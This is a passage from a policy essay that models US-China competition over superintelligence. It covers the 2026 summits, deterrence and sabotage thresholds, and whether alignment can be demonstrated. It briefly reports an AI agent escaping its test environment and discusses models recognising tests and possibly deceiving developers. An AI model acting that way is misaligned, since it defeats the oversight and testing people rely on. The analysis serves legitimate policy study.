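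The exchange does show that a safety warning can arouse suspicion in Beijing when it comes with a plan to keep China behind. Amodei's letter also repeated his view that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. Many Chinese observers regarded the proposed slowdown as another way to preserve the American lead.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. At the first meeting, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. This promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements. A commentary from Tsinghua University later criticized Beijing for not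 saying publicly what it wanted from the dialogue, which left Washington to shape much of the agenda.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for the first session in New York in the week of the September summit. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails that same week. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy and public stance do not fully match.

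Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists as its seventh item a dialogue on the "risks and benefits related to AI", with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the White House also announced the dialogue and the November exchange. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says both governments announced the incident channel.

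The two governments' accounts differ in other ways. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which does not appear in the Chinese list. According to the Chinese readout, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that he wanted the two countries to cooperate more on it. If so, he said this only hours after writing that he wanted to leave AI where it was. The White House had published no readout of its own by the following morning. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

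The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This English account includes no remarks by Trump on AI. Yang and Wang's fuller Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), says Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation, which sounds more like an offer of trade than a warning.

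Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a more definite result, telling CNBC that both leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Chinese accounts by Xinhua and by Yang and Wang include Xi's general call to keep AI under human control but don't mention military decisions.

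| Summit | What both governments announced | What only Washington reported | What only Beijing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI between the governments | That the talks would cover "AI protocols" | Nothing further of substance |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | A shared preference for the term "super intelligence" | Trump's remark that AI concerns the future of humanity |
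| Shenzhen, November | That the leaders had discussed AI | Guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control, and Trump's interest in cooperating on superintelligence |

None of these measures limits building superintelligence. A government could keep humans in charge of every military decision while its companies raced through an intelligence recursion. The incident channel is more relevant to losing control, because AI systems have already escaped test environments. The Tsinghua commentary cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems during testing. But a channel for reporting such accidents is useful even to governments that consider them ordinary security failures.

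### Which of the four beliefs each government has affirmed

The public record supports the following rough comparison.

| Belief | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | Not clearly, because officials use the word for AI in general | Not directly, though the safety framework describes AI that could take control from humans |
| It is near | No | No |
| It may escape human control | Trump has denied it, while the 2025 plan concedes that AI systems are hard to predict | Yes, in the safety framework, as a future risk |
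| Its escape would harm the builder | No | By implication, since the framework describes a danger to all humanity |

China has therefore gone further than the United States in writing, especially in saying that AI may escape control. Neither government has said that superintelligence is near. This omission matters for deterrence because a leader who thinks the danger is decades away has little reason to stop a project today, or to risk war over another country's.

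The belief that an escaped AI would harm the country that built it is easy to miss because it seems obvious. Analysts told ABC News that an extinction caused by AI would devastate both the United States and China. A government could accept this in principle and still assume that only a careless rival would lose control. China's framework warns about AI in general and does not compare the risk of escape from Chinese and American projects.

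A government may fear losing control of AI but keep quiet to avoid alarming the public or weakening its negotiating position. It may also profess that fear to slow a rival or look responsible abroad, so neither silence nor public statements settle what either government believes. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg suggests that the language of human control helps Beijing present itself as the responsible power. Trump has an incentive to play down the danger, because admitting it would strengthen the case for regulation he opposes.

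### Chinese doubts about language models

Some influential Chinese scientists doubt that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can lead to superintelligence on their own. They argue that general intelligence will need other methods, such as imitating the brain or giving AI a body so it can learn about the physical world. William Hannas and colleagues documented this view in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

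One prominent doubter is Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national body that advises the government. If China's leaders listen to people like Zhu, they may see the American lead in language models as a commercial problem and not fear that an American company is about to produce a superintelligence. This would weaken their fear of both a rival's dominance and a loss of control.

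But people who doubt language models may still think general intelligence is achievable. In 2023 Zhu proposed that China treat artificial general intelligence as a national priority on the scale of its nuclear weapons and satellite programme. Someone with his views might support a race but expect a different technology to win it. Language models have also become far more capable since Hannas and colleagues wrote, so some doubters may have changed their minds.

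Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek, compared Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. This is an extreme statement of the fear of dominance, but it comes from one engineer, not a government.

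Worries about losing control seem concentrated among specialists. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA, says that Chinese AI safety researchers are very concerned about it, but that the public rarely discusses existential threats. The researchers may have shaped the safety framework, but it is harder to tell whether they have persuaded anyone who decides how much China spends on AI or how fast its companies should develop it.

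### Whether China is racing at all

One argument that China is not racing to superintelligence rests on its public behavior, in which Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race has been created and promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States. Some of these people probably believe it, but it also benefits technology companies that lobby against regulation.

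China's national policy also suggests that Beijing does not expect superintelligence to settle everything within a few years, since a government that did would have less reason to promote the wide use of today's AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70 per cent of certain key areas by 2027. Its "AI Plus" plan is mainly about using AI in industry, science and public services.

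Chinese companies also give away many of their best models by publishing the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to download. This would be an odd choice for a country that thought its models would soon give it a decisive strategic advantage. It makes more sense as a way to win customers and undercut American companies that keep their models closed. But a government that expected such an advantage could still encourage open releases for now and order companies to stop once the models became strategically important.

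Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public". A secret project would not appear in speeches or national plans. China might also be racing as fast as it can with too few advanced chips, in which case the shortage would look like restraint. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, thinks Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. That view implies intense competition, but China could compete for markets, military uses and prestige without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

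The American side is more openly competitive. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The commission does not make policy, but Trump's own language leaves little doubt that he wants to win. He is less clear about what he wants to win, because the "AI" in his slogan includes everything from chips to chatbots.

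### Chips, spending and testing

A government's choices about chips involve sacrifices and may reveal more about its views than its speeches do. Whether Washington feared that a Chinese superintelligence would dominate America or that it would escape and ruin everyone, it would have reason not to sell China the chips to build one. Yet the United States has repeatedly relaxed its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. It also suggests that American officials do not think China is close to a dangerous threshold.

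Beijing wants the controls relaxed further, and Roytburg reports that this was among Xi's main requests in September. Beijing would ask for more chips whether it was racing to superintelligence or only wanted its companies to compete in ordinary markets.

Washington tightened its policy again in November, placing new limits on advanced chip exports shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips were still unresolved when the leaders parted. These reversals are easier to explain as bargaining over trade and security than as the result of a settled view about superintelligence. Even a consistent ban would not show which fear motivated it, because denying chips to a rival would not stop America's own projects.

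Spending is similarly ambiguous. Most of the money on both sides came from companies hoping for profits, so it is poor evidence of what either government believed about superintelligence. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. That month Amazon was planning capital spending of around $100 billion for 2025 alone. The gap suggests that China was not matching the American effort, but export controls also limited what Chinese companies could buy.

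Rules for testing AI bear more directly on fear of losing control, since they apply to a country's own systems. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before companies release many generative AI services to the public. The technical requirements for these assessments, published in 2024, listed 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy, but not a model escaping human control. The standards committee that published them warned later that year of AI seizing control from humans.

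In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for the federal government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration renamed it. Under the 2025 plan, it examines models for national security risks by agreement with companies and cannot forbid a release. Neither country's rules at that time required a developer to show that it could keep control of a system before training a more powerful one, which is the requirement that a government afraid of its own superintelligence would most want.

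## When rivals disagree about the danger

The two governments may never be equally afraid of losing control. One could see superintelligence as a threat to its survival while the other still saw it as a prize, and the difference could last for years. Most models of the race leave out this difference. Roussel and colleagues assume that ruin would be equally bad for both states, and leave unequal beliefs to future work. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the benefits and risks alike, and note that different assessments would change the countries' choices.

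### What the two sides might disagree about

Rivals could disagree about the chance of ruin (q), its cost (C), or whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Disagreements about chance and cost can produce the same behaviour. Take two evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model, with the whole prize going to the winner (W = 1) and little uncertainty about who will win (σ = 0.1). If racing adds the same speed whatever a state believes about the danger, a state will hold back alongside a careful rival only when

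q(1 + C) ≥ 0.39

At the model's standard 15 per cent chance of ruin, a government will hold back from racing only if it considers ruin at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it considers ruin ten times as bad (C = 10), a 3.5 per cent chance is enough to deter it, but it will still race if it puts the chance at 2 per cent.

A government can revise its estimate of the chance of losing control when it sees new evidence, such as an AI system escaping during a test. But no test can settle how bad it considers ruin compared with victory or defeat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, although its model treats the two as equally bad. If the model treated conquest as less bad, breaking an agreement could become more tempting, particularly for a state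 that thinks ruin is unlikely, because losing a race would be less terrible.

A government that thinks superintelligence is impossible doesn't fear that it will cause ruin or let a rival dominate. It won't race to build superintelligence, but it has no reason to limit its AI industry either. Delaney suggests that Chinese doubts about language models could leave China working on other methods until an American superintelligence took it by surprise. Persuading a sceptical government of the danger could lead it to start racing, because evidence that superintelligence could escape control is also evidence that someone could build it.

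### A fearful state against an unafraid one

Suppose a fearful state rates the harm from ruin at 10 and its rival rates it at 1, and both accept the 15 per cent chance. For evenly matched states, the threshold for holding back is 1.59 against a careful rival and 8.86 against a racing one. The fearful state is above both thresholds, so it holds back whatever its rival does. The rival is below both, so it races whatever the fearful state does, and neither needs to know what the other believes to make its choice.

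These are the average payoffs, with the fearful state's first. Each state uses its own scale, on which a safe win is 1 and defeat is 0.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful state holds back | 0.50, 0.50 | −1.04, 0.57 |
| Fearful state races | −0.53, 0.06 | −1.08, 0.28 |

The fearful state ends up with an 18 per cent chance of winning. Its rival has about a 70 per cent chance of winning safely, and the chance of ruin is 12 per cent. The rival does care about ruin, since C = 1 means that it prefers defeat to ruin as strongly as it prefers a safe win to defeat.

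### What the fearful state can do

Accepting the risk is barely better for the fearful state than racing. If the state put the chance of ruin at 13 per cent instead of 15, it would race. A rival that saw no danger would welcome the fearful state's restraint, and might take it as a sign of weakness or lack of money.

If a state that fears losing control of AI races anyway, a rival that does not share its fear would see normal competition, and the race would suggest that the state's earlier warnings were insincere. The fearful state might justify racing by telling itself that it is the safer of the two. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* links this reasoning to the "unilateralist's curse", in which each side rushes because it trusts only itself with the technology, which increases the danger for everyone.

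Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if an opponent is certain to race, but argue that states can influence whether the opponent does. In this example, the fearful state could threaten to race if its rival does. Carrying out the threat would lower its own payoff by only 0.03 but would cut the rival's from 0.57 to 0.28. Since joint restraint would give the rival 0.50, the rival would do better to hold back, as long as it believed the threat and the fearful state could see in time whether the rival had held back. A state that promises to hold back unconditionally gives up this leverage.

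The next table compares this threat with the other ways to make the rival hold back. The last column is for a rival that sees no chance of losing control and so values a race against a careful opponent at 0.82. The sabotage figures assume, as in the earlier illustration, that a state loses 0.2 if sabotage stops its project.

| Method | Rival that puts the chance of ruin at 15% and C at 1 | Rival that sees no chance of ruin |
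|---|---|---|
| Threat to race in return | Enough | Leaves it indifferent |
| Persuasion | Raise its estimate of the chance to about 19%, or of C to 1.59 | Raise its estimate of the chance from zero to about 19%, if C is 1 |
| Payment | Worth 7% of a safe win | Worth 32% of a safe win |
| Threat of sabotage | More than a 9% chance of success | More than a 31% chance of success |

Persuasion looks feasible because the rival would not have to become as frightened as the fearful state. The fearful state is holding back anyway, so the rival's fear would only have to pass the lower threshold. But the rival has reason to distrust the warning, because it comes from the competitor that would gain most if the rival slowed down. Amodei's letter met with this distrust in China. Delaney lists raising China's concern about racing as one step that Americans could take if they prefer mutual deterrence to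 an American race. If that worked, China would also have more reason to sabotage American projects.

The payment seems small compared with what the fearful state would gain from joint restraint, which would raise its payoff from −1.04 to 0.50. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this kind of bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, where a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but if technological supremacy is very valuable, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

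A rival that saw no danger might wonder why its competitor was offering so much, and conclude that the competitor expected to lose. Any rival would also have an incentive to exaggerate its indifference to the danger to get a higher price. If it was paid in chips or research and then broke the agreement, the payment would help it race. Payment suits a government that thinks superintelligence is impossible, because it would be selling something it considers worthless, but the agreement would have to avoid restricting its ordinary AI industry.

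The sabotage figures count against the claim that deterrence needs both sides to fear losing control. In the example, the fearful state holds back on its own, and a modest threat is enough to restrain its rival. But the figures leave out how the rival would interpret the threat. A rival that sees no danger may regard its project as ordinary research, not the bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter. It also has trouble believing that anyone would risk war over a fear it considers groundless, so the obvious explanation to it is that the saboteur wants to win.

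If a state attacks a rival's AI project because it fears losing control of AI, a rival that thinks the project is safe may see the attack as a bid for dominance. The rival may then retaliate, hide its project or hurry to finish. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Even perfect intelligence would not justify an attack to a government that thought the project was safe. The fearful state could make its motive easier to believe by stopping its own project first and letting the rival inspect it, which a state seeking dominance would be unlikely to do.

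### Mistakes about what the other side believes

Two states can also race when they agree about the danger but do not know that they agree. Suppose each puts C at 5. Each would hold back if it expected the other to, and joint restraint would be worth 0.50 to each. But if each thinks the other puts C at 1, each expects a race and joins it, and each gets −0.33 on average. Learning that the other was afraid would not be enough to prevent this. Washington might know that Beijing was afraid but believe that Beijing thought Washington was not. Washington would then expect Beijing to race out of distrust, and would race too.

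Such mistakes matter only when C is between 1.59 and 8.86, because outside that range a state's choice does not depend on its rival's. At C = 5, misplaced distrust does more harm than misplaced trust. A state that races when its rival would have held back is 0.42 worse off than if it had also held back, while a state that holds back when its rival races is 0.11 worse off than if it had raced too.

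Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how much states know about each other's capabilities, but not how much they know about each other's view of the danger. They added luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so the state with the better performance does not always win. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

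As in the earlier model, states that learn they are close cut corners on safety, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. On the same scale, Roussel and colleagues' σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to decisiveness values of 10 and 5. The models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that openness could make a race to superintelligence safer or more dangerous, depending on how predictable the winner is.

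Their best example of a costly mistake is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to discourage the Americans. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. A government that hid its fear of superintelligence to look strong could similarly provoke its rival.

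Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to modelling unequal fear, because they let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. In their model, a state that minds disaster more chooses a lower level of safety against a careless rival than against one like itself. In the example from Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state with C = 10 stays careful whatever its rival does. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind disaster more than autocracies, partly because democracies tend to take more care to reduce casualties in war. That is weak evidence about superintelligence, but their result does not depend on which government is careless.

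Emery-Xu and colleagues also propose a version in which each state has a private belief about how decisive the race is. A state that thinks small leads matter little might still cut corners if it believes its rival thinks they matter a lot.

A later model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), has two firms that would each prefer to stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did. Each fears that its competitor is a "crazy type" that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China, where the crazy type would be a government that sees no danger at all.

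If each firm has little trust that the other is rational, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever, and that probability falls with the square of the odds that a firm's competitor is the crazy type. At moderate trust, faster detection of a competitor's decision to stop can make matters worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

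In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so even a frightened firm keeps going if its competitor does. If the fearful state in the earlier example were in that position, it would have to either race or change its rival's behaviour.

### When the difference does less harm

Disagreement is less dangerous if the unafraid state is far behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with C at 10 for the leader and 1 for the laggard, a lead of 0.3 reduces the chance of ruin from 12 per cent to about 3 per cent, although the laggard still races. A lead of 0.5 reduces it to less than half a per cent.

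In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard may not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This holds if the laggard is not very capable or the two states are only moderately hostile, so the finding is less reassuring when a capable laggard is bitterly hostile to the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then has less influence over the total risk, so it takes less care.

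If the unafraid state is ahead, it matters whether the rivals disagree about how bad ruin would be or how likely it is. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 that considers ruin no worse than defeat still holds back if it accepts the 15 per cent chance of ruin, but it races if it puts the chance below 3.7 per cent. A fearful laggard that stayed careful would then have only a 1 per cent chance of winning, and at C = 10 it would race too.

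A state that doesn't fear losing control of AI may also accept restraint because it fears its rival's dominance. In the example of two evenly matched states, a race in which both take risks is worth 0.28 to the unafraid state, so it would accept a complete halt that it valued at 0.40, but only if it expected the fearful state to race otherwise. If it expected the fearful state to hold back regardless, it would prefer to race, because racing would then be worth 0.57.

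Two rivals could sign the same agreement for different reasons, one because it fears losing control of AI and the other because it fears losing the race, and both would want inspections. The agreement would be weakest if the state that fears only losing the race pulled ahead in secret or found a way to race without being caught, because it would then have less of that fear and no other reason to comply.

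## When one side believes alignment is solved

A government that still thinks ruin would be terrible can quickly lose its fear of superintelligence if its scientists persuade it that they have solved alignment. The scientists might be wrong, but the government would still act on the belief, and its rival would have to respond without knowing what the scientists know.

### What changes for the builder

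Suppose a government considers ruin three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3), and its scientists persuade it that the chance of ruin is 1 per cent rather than 15. In the earlier illustration of deterrence, a race that nobody stops is then worth 0.96 to it instead of 0.40. The chance of sabotage needed to deter it rises from 17 to 57 per cent, almost the 58 per cent needed to deter a government with no fear of ruin. A government with C = 4 would hold back without any threat if it put the chance of ruin at 15 per cent, but at 1 per cent it too would race unless it put the chance of sabotage above 57 per cent.

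The model by Roussel and colleagues gives a similar result. At a 15 per cent risk, two evenly matched states will each hold back if the other is careful and C is at least 1.59. At a 1 per cent risk, C has to be at least 37.8, assuming racing still adds as much speed. The 37.8 figure comes from applying the model's formula to a case Roussel and colleagues do not discuss, and the 57 per cent figure comes from the illustration's invented numbers, so neither is a published finding.

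The threshold depends heavily on the assumption about speed. In the model as published, a state gains speed only by accepting danger, so racing at a 1 per cent risk would raise an evenly matched state's chance of winning only from 50 to 52 per cent. The threshold would then be about 3.8 rather than 37.8. The lower figure is better if the new method makes slow, careful work a little safer. The higher figure is closer if the method lets developers go at full speed safely, which a government that thought it had solved alignment would probably expect.

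A mistaken belief would have the same effect on the government's choice. If the true chance of ruin is still 15 per cent, a government with C = 4 would value the race at 0.95 when it is really worth 0.25, less than the 0.30 it could get by holding back.

### What the rival sees

If the rival believes the claim, it expects its opponent to have an obedient superintelligence; otherwise, it expects its opponent to build something that nobody can control. The table uses the earlier formula for what a state loses if it lets the builder finish, counting domination as a loss of 1 and ruin as a loss of 3.

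| Rival's view of the claim | Chance of ruin | Expected loss if the builder finishes | What the rival mainly fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment works | 1% | 1.02 | Domination |
| Alignment does not work | 15% | 1.30 | Domination, and ruin for everyone |

A rival that believes alignment is solved expects the builder's superintelligence to dominate it, while a rival that doubts this fears ruin, which would be worse. The rival expected neither outcome while the builder was holding back. Now it expects the builder to go ahead, so it has a strong reason to sabotage the project whether or not it believes alignment is solved. It also has reason to act early, because a finished superintelligence might be able to defeat any attack.

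A rival that thinks someone has found a way to control superintelligence may become less afraid of its own project and try to steal or reproduce the method. It might then join the race instead of attacking, and fear of ruin would no longer restrain either state.

The builder can foresee all this, so it has reason to keep the breakthrough secret until the system is ready. The rival can expect this secrecy, so it will not take silence as proof that there has been no breakthrough. A rumour could alarm it as much as an announcement.

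### Why a promise would not be enough

The builder could promise not to use its superintelligence against anyone. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why such a promise may fail even between governments that understand each other's motives perfectly. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot guarantee how it will act later. Once it has the power to demand more, it will have an incentive to do so, and its rival knows this in advance. Even if the rival does not expect a later attack, it may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning, because it fears the terms it would have to accept to keep the peace.

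Invented figures can illustrate Fearon's model. Two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each values every future year at 10 per cent less than the year before, so the whole future is worth 10. The builder now has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, so a rival that attacks can expect 5 minus the cost of the war. If the builder's chance will be 90 per cent next year, a rival that waits can expect at most 1.9, even if the builder concedes everything this year. The rival then does better to attack if the war would cost it less than 4, or 40 per cent of everything in dispute. If the builder's chance will rise only to 55 per cent, the rival does better to wait, even if the war would cost it nothing.

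The size and speed of the change therefore matter a great deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* also finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of war before one state builds it.

Solving alignment would make this problem worse, because a country that could control its superintelligence would gain bargaining power over its rivals. A superintelligence that obeys nobody gives its builder no such power and endangers every country.

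There are two reasons for caution. First, a nuclear war could easily do more harm than losing everything in dispute, so the model supports covert sabotage more than missile strikes. Second, Fearon makes only a limited claim about his main historical example, Germany in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But he thinks this fear only made Berlin more willing to risk war and did not cause the war on its own, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

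### How safety gains can increase the danger

Even a real improvement in safety can make a catastrophe more likely if it encourages states to take risks they had been avoiding. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

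In one example, one state is ahead and both consider defeat 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful AI has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both can be content to wait. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful AI they have. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore end their caution, and the overall chance of disaster could rise. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

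The same thing can happen in the illustration of deterrence. If better alignment lowers the chance of ruin from 15 to 10 per cent, racing is worth 0.50 to the builder with C = 4. That builder now goes ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 29 per cent. If nobody stops it, the actual chance of ruin rises from zero, when the builder was deterred, to 10 per cent. Alignment would have to improve much further before the danger became small again.

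In the model by Stafford and colleagues, this effect is weaker between bitter enemies, because they may already be deploying their most dangerous technology, and making it safer then only makes a disaster less likely. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when fear or deterrence is restraining the two sides. In the model, a state that completely masters the technology has no risk of causing a disaster with it, but that state also deploys at once and wins. A rival afraid of domination would want to prevent this outcome.

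### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The Cold War offers a partial precedent for a state claiming to have found a way out of a shared danger. On 23 March 1983, Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (Reagan, 1983, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*). The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) researched ways to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. Reagan said it might not succeed before the end of the century. He also admitted that defences could look aggressive if the country that built them kept its offensive weapons.

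The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, took them that way. Four days later he told Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, that the plan was "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". *Soviet Views on SDI* (FitzGerald, 1987) examines what Soviet leaders, officers and experts wrote about the programme for readers at home. These writers said that it could not protect the American population and that it was an attempt to gain the ability to strike first.

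These two criticisms are compatible. A leaky shield would be little use against a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Moscow could therefore be alarmed by SDI without believing it would work as advertised. Similarly, a rival that heard a claim about alignment could see even a partial success as a threat.

Reagan tried to reassure the Soviet Union by proposing a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record of his meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, shows that Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or milk factories. Reagan said he would give up the missile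 defence project if he thought others would not benefit from it, and Gorbachev answered that he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

That last remark would apply to alignment too. A president could sincerely offer to share a method that he did not understand and that a private company controlled. China would have to judge whether the company and later presidents would honour the offer.

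The Soviet Union's next steps are more encouraging. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs its response from Soviet documents. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of the most advanced weapons, such as lasers, were unlikely before about 2000. In July 1985 the government approved research on its own missile defences but did not commit to deploying them. It later concentrated on improved missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could overcome an American shield. At Reykjavik it offered large cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Washington refused to limit SDI. A year later it dropped its objections and signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

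So the claimed breakthrough made arms control harder for a time, but it did not provoke an attack. Moscow doubted the technology, expected to have many years to respond and knew of countermeasures. A government facing a superintelligence project might have only months to respond, and might have no countermeasure that would work against a system that had escaped control. A failed alignment method could also ruin both sides, whereas a failed SDI would have left them about as vulnerable as before.

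### Whether anyone could show that alignment works

AI companies often report that a new model misbehaves less in their tests than the previous one. These results are useful evidence about that model, but they do not show that anyone could control a superintelligence, which may find ways to deceive its developers that current systems cannot. Even for current systems, the results are hard to interpret because leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to Rendall and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's 2026 safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model as part of their evidence.

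Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a system is safe if a dangerous system would be likely to pass too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a new system would escape control, and that a safe system would always pass its tests. If a dangerous system would recognise every test and behave well, a pass leaves the chance at 15 per cent. If a dangerous system would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance to 8 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the tests would have to catch about 94 per cent of dangerous systems. Repeating the tests would not help if a dangerous system recognised them all.

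Two governments could also draw different conclusions from the same test result. If Washington thought its tests caught 94 per cent of dangerous systems and Beijing thought they caught only half, Washington might put the risk of ruin after a pass at 1 per cent while Beijing put it at 8 per cent. Both could be honest and careful, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by experiment, because that would mean building hundreds of superintelligences and counting how many escaped.

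Rendall and colleagues add that a system aligned at first might not stay that way, particularly if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems. They also worry that apparent success would make governments and companies complacent, just as people treat nuclear deterrence as permanently reliable because it has not yet failed. An alignment method that had worked on several generations of AI could inspire the same confidence shortly before failing on a more capable one.

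On present evidence, a government told that its scientists had solved alignment would have to rely heavily on their judgement, and its rival would have much less reason to trust them. Better evidence could emerge, for example from methods that reveal a system's goals without relying on how it behaves in tests.

### Sharing the method

The builder could give its alignment method to the rival. If the method works and both states are going to race anyway, this would make everyone safer. Suppose the states are evenly matched and the method reduces the risk of ruin from 15 to 1 per cent. If only the builder has it, the overall risk is 8 per cent, because each state is equally likely to win. If both have it, the risk is 1 per cent.

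If the method does not work, sharing it spreads false confidence. In the earlier example of a careful state facing a racing one, the chance of ruin was 12 per cent. If the careful state adopts the method, loses its fear and races too, the chance rises to 15 per cent. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to delay sharing safety research until it has advanced far enough to reduce the risk substantially.

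Sharing an alignment method would also do little to solve the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In earlier centuries, balance-of-power politics expected states that gained territory to let their rivals make compensating gains. But a rival that received only a method for controlling superintelligence, and was still a year behind in building one, would still expect to be dominated.

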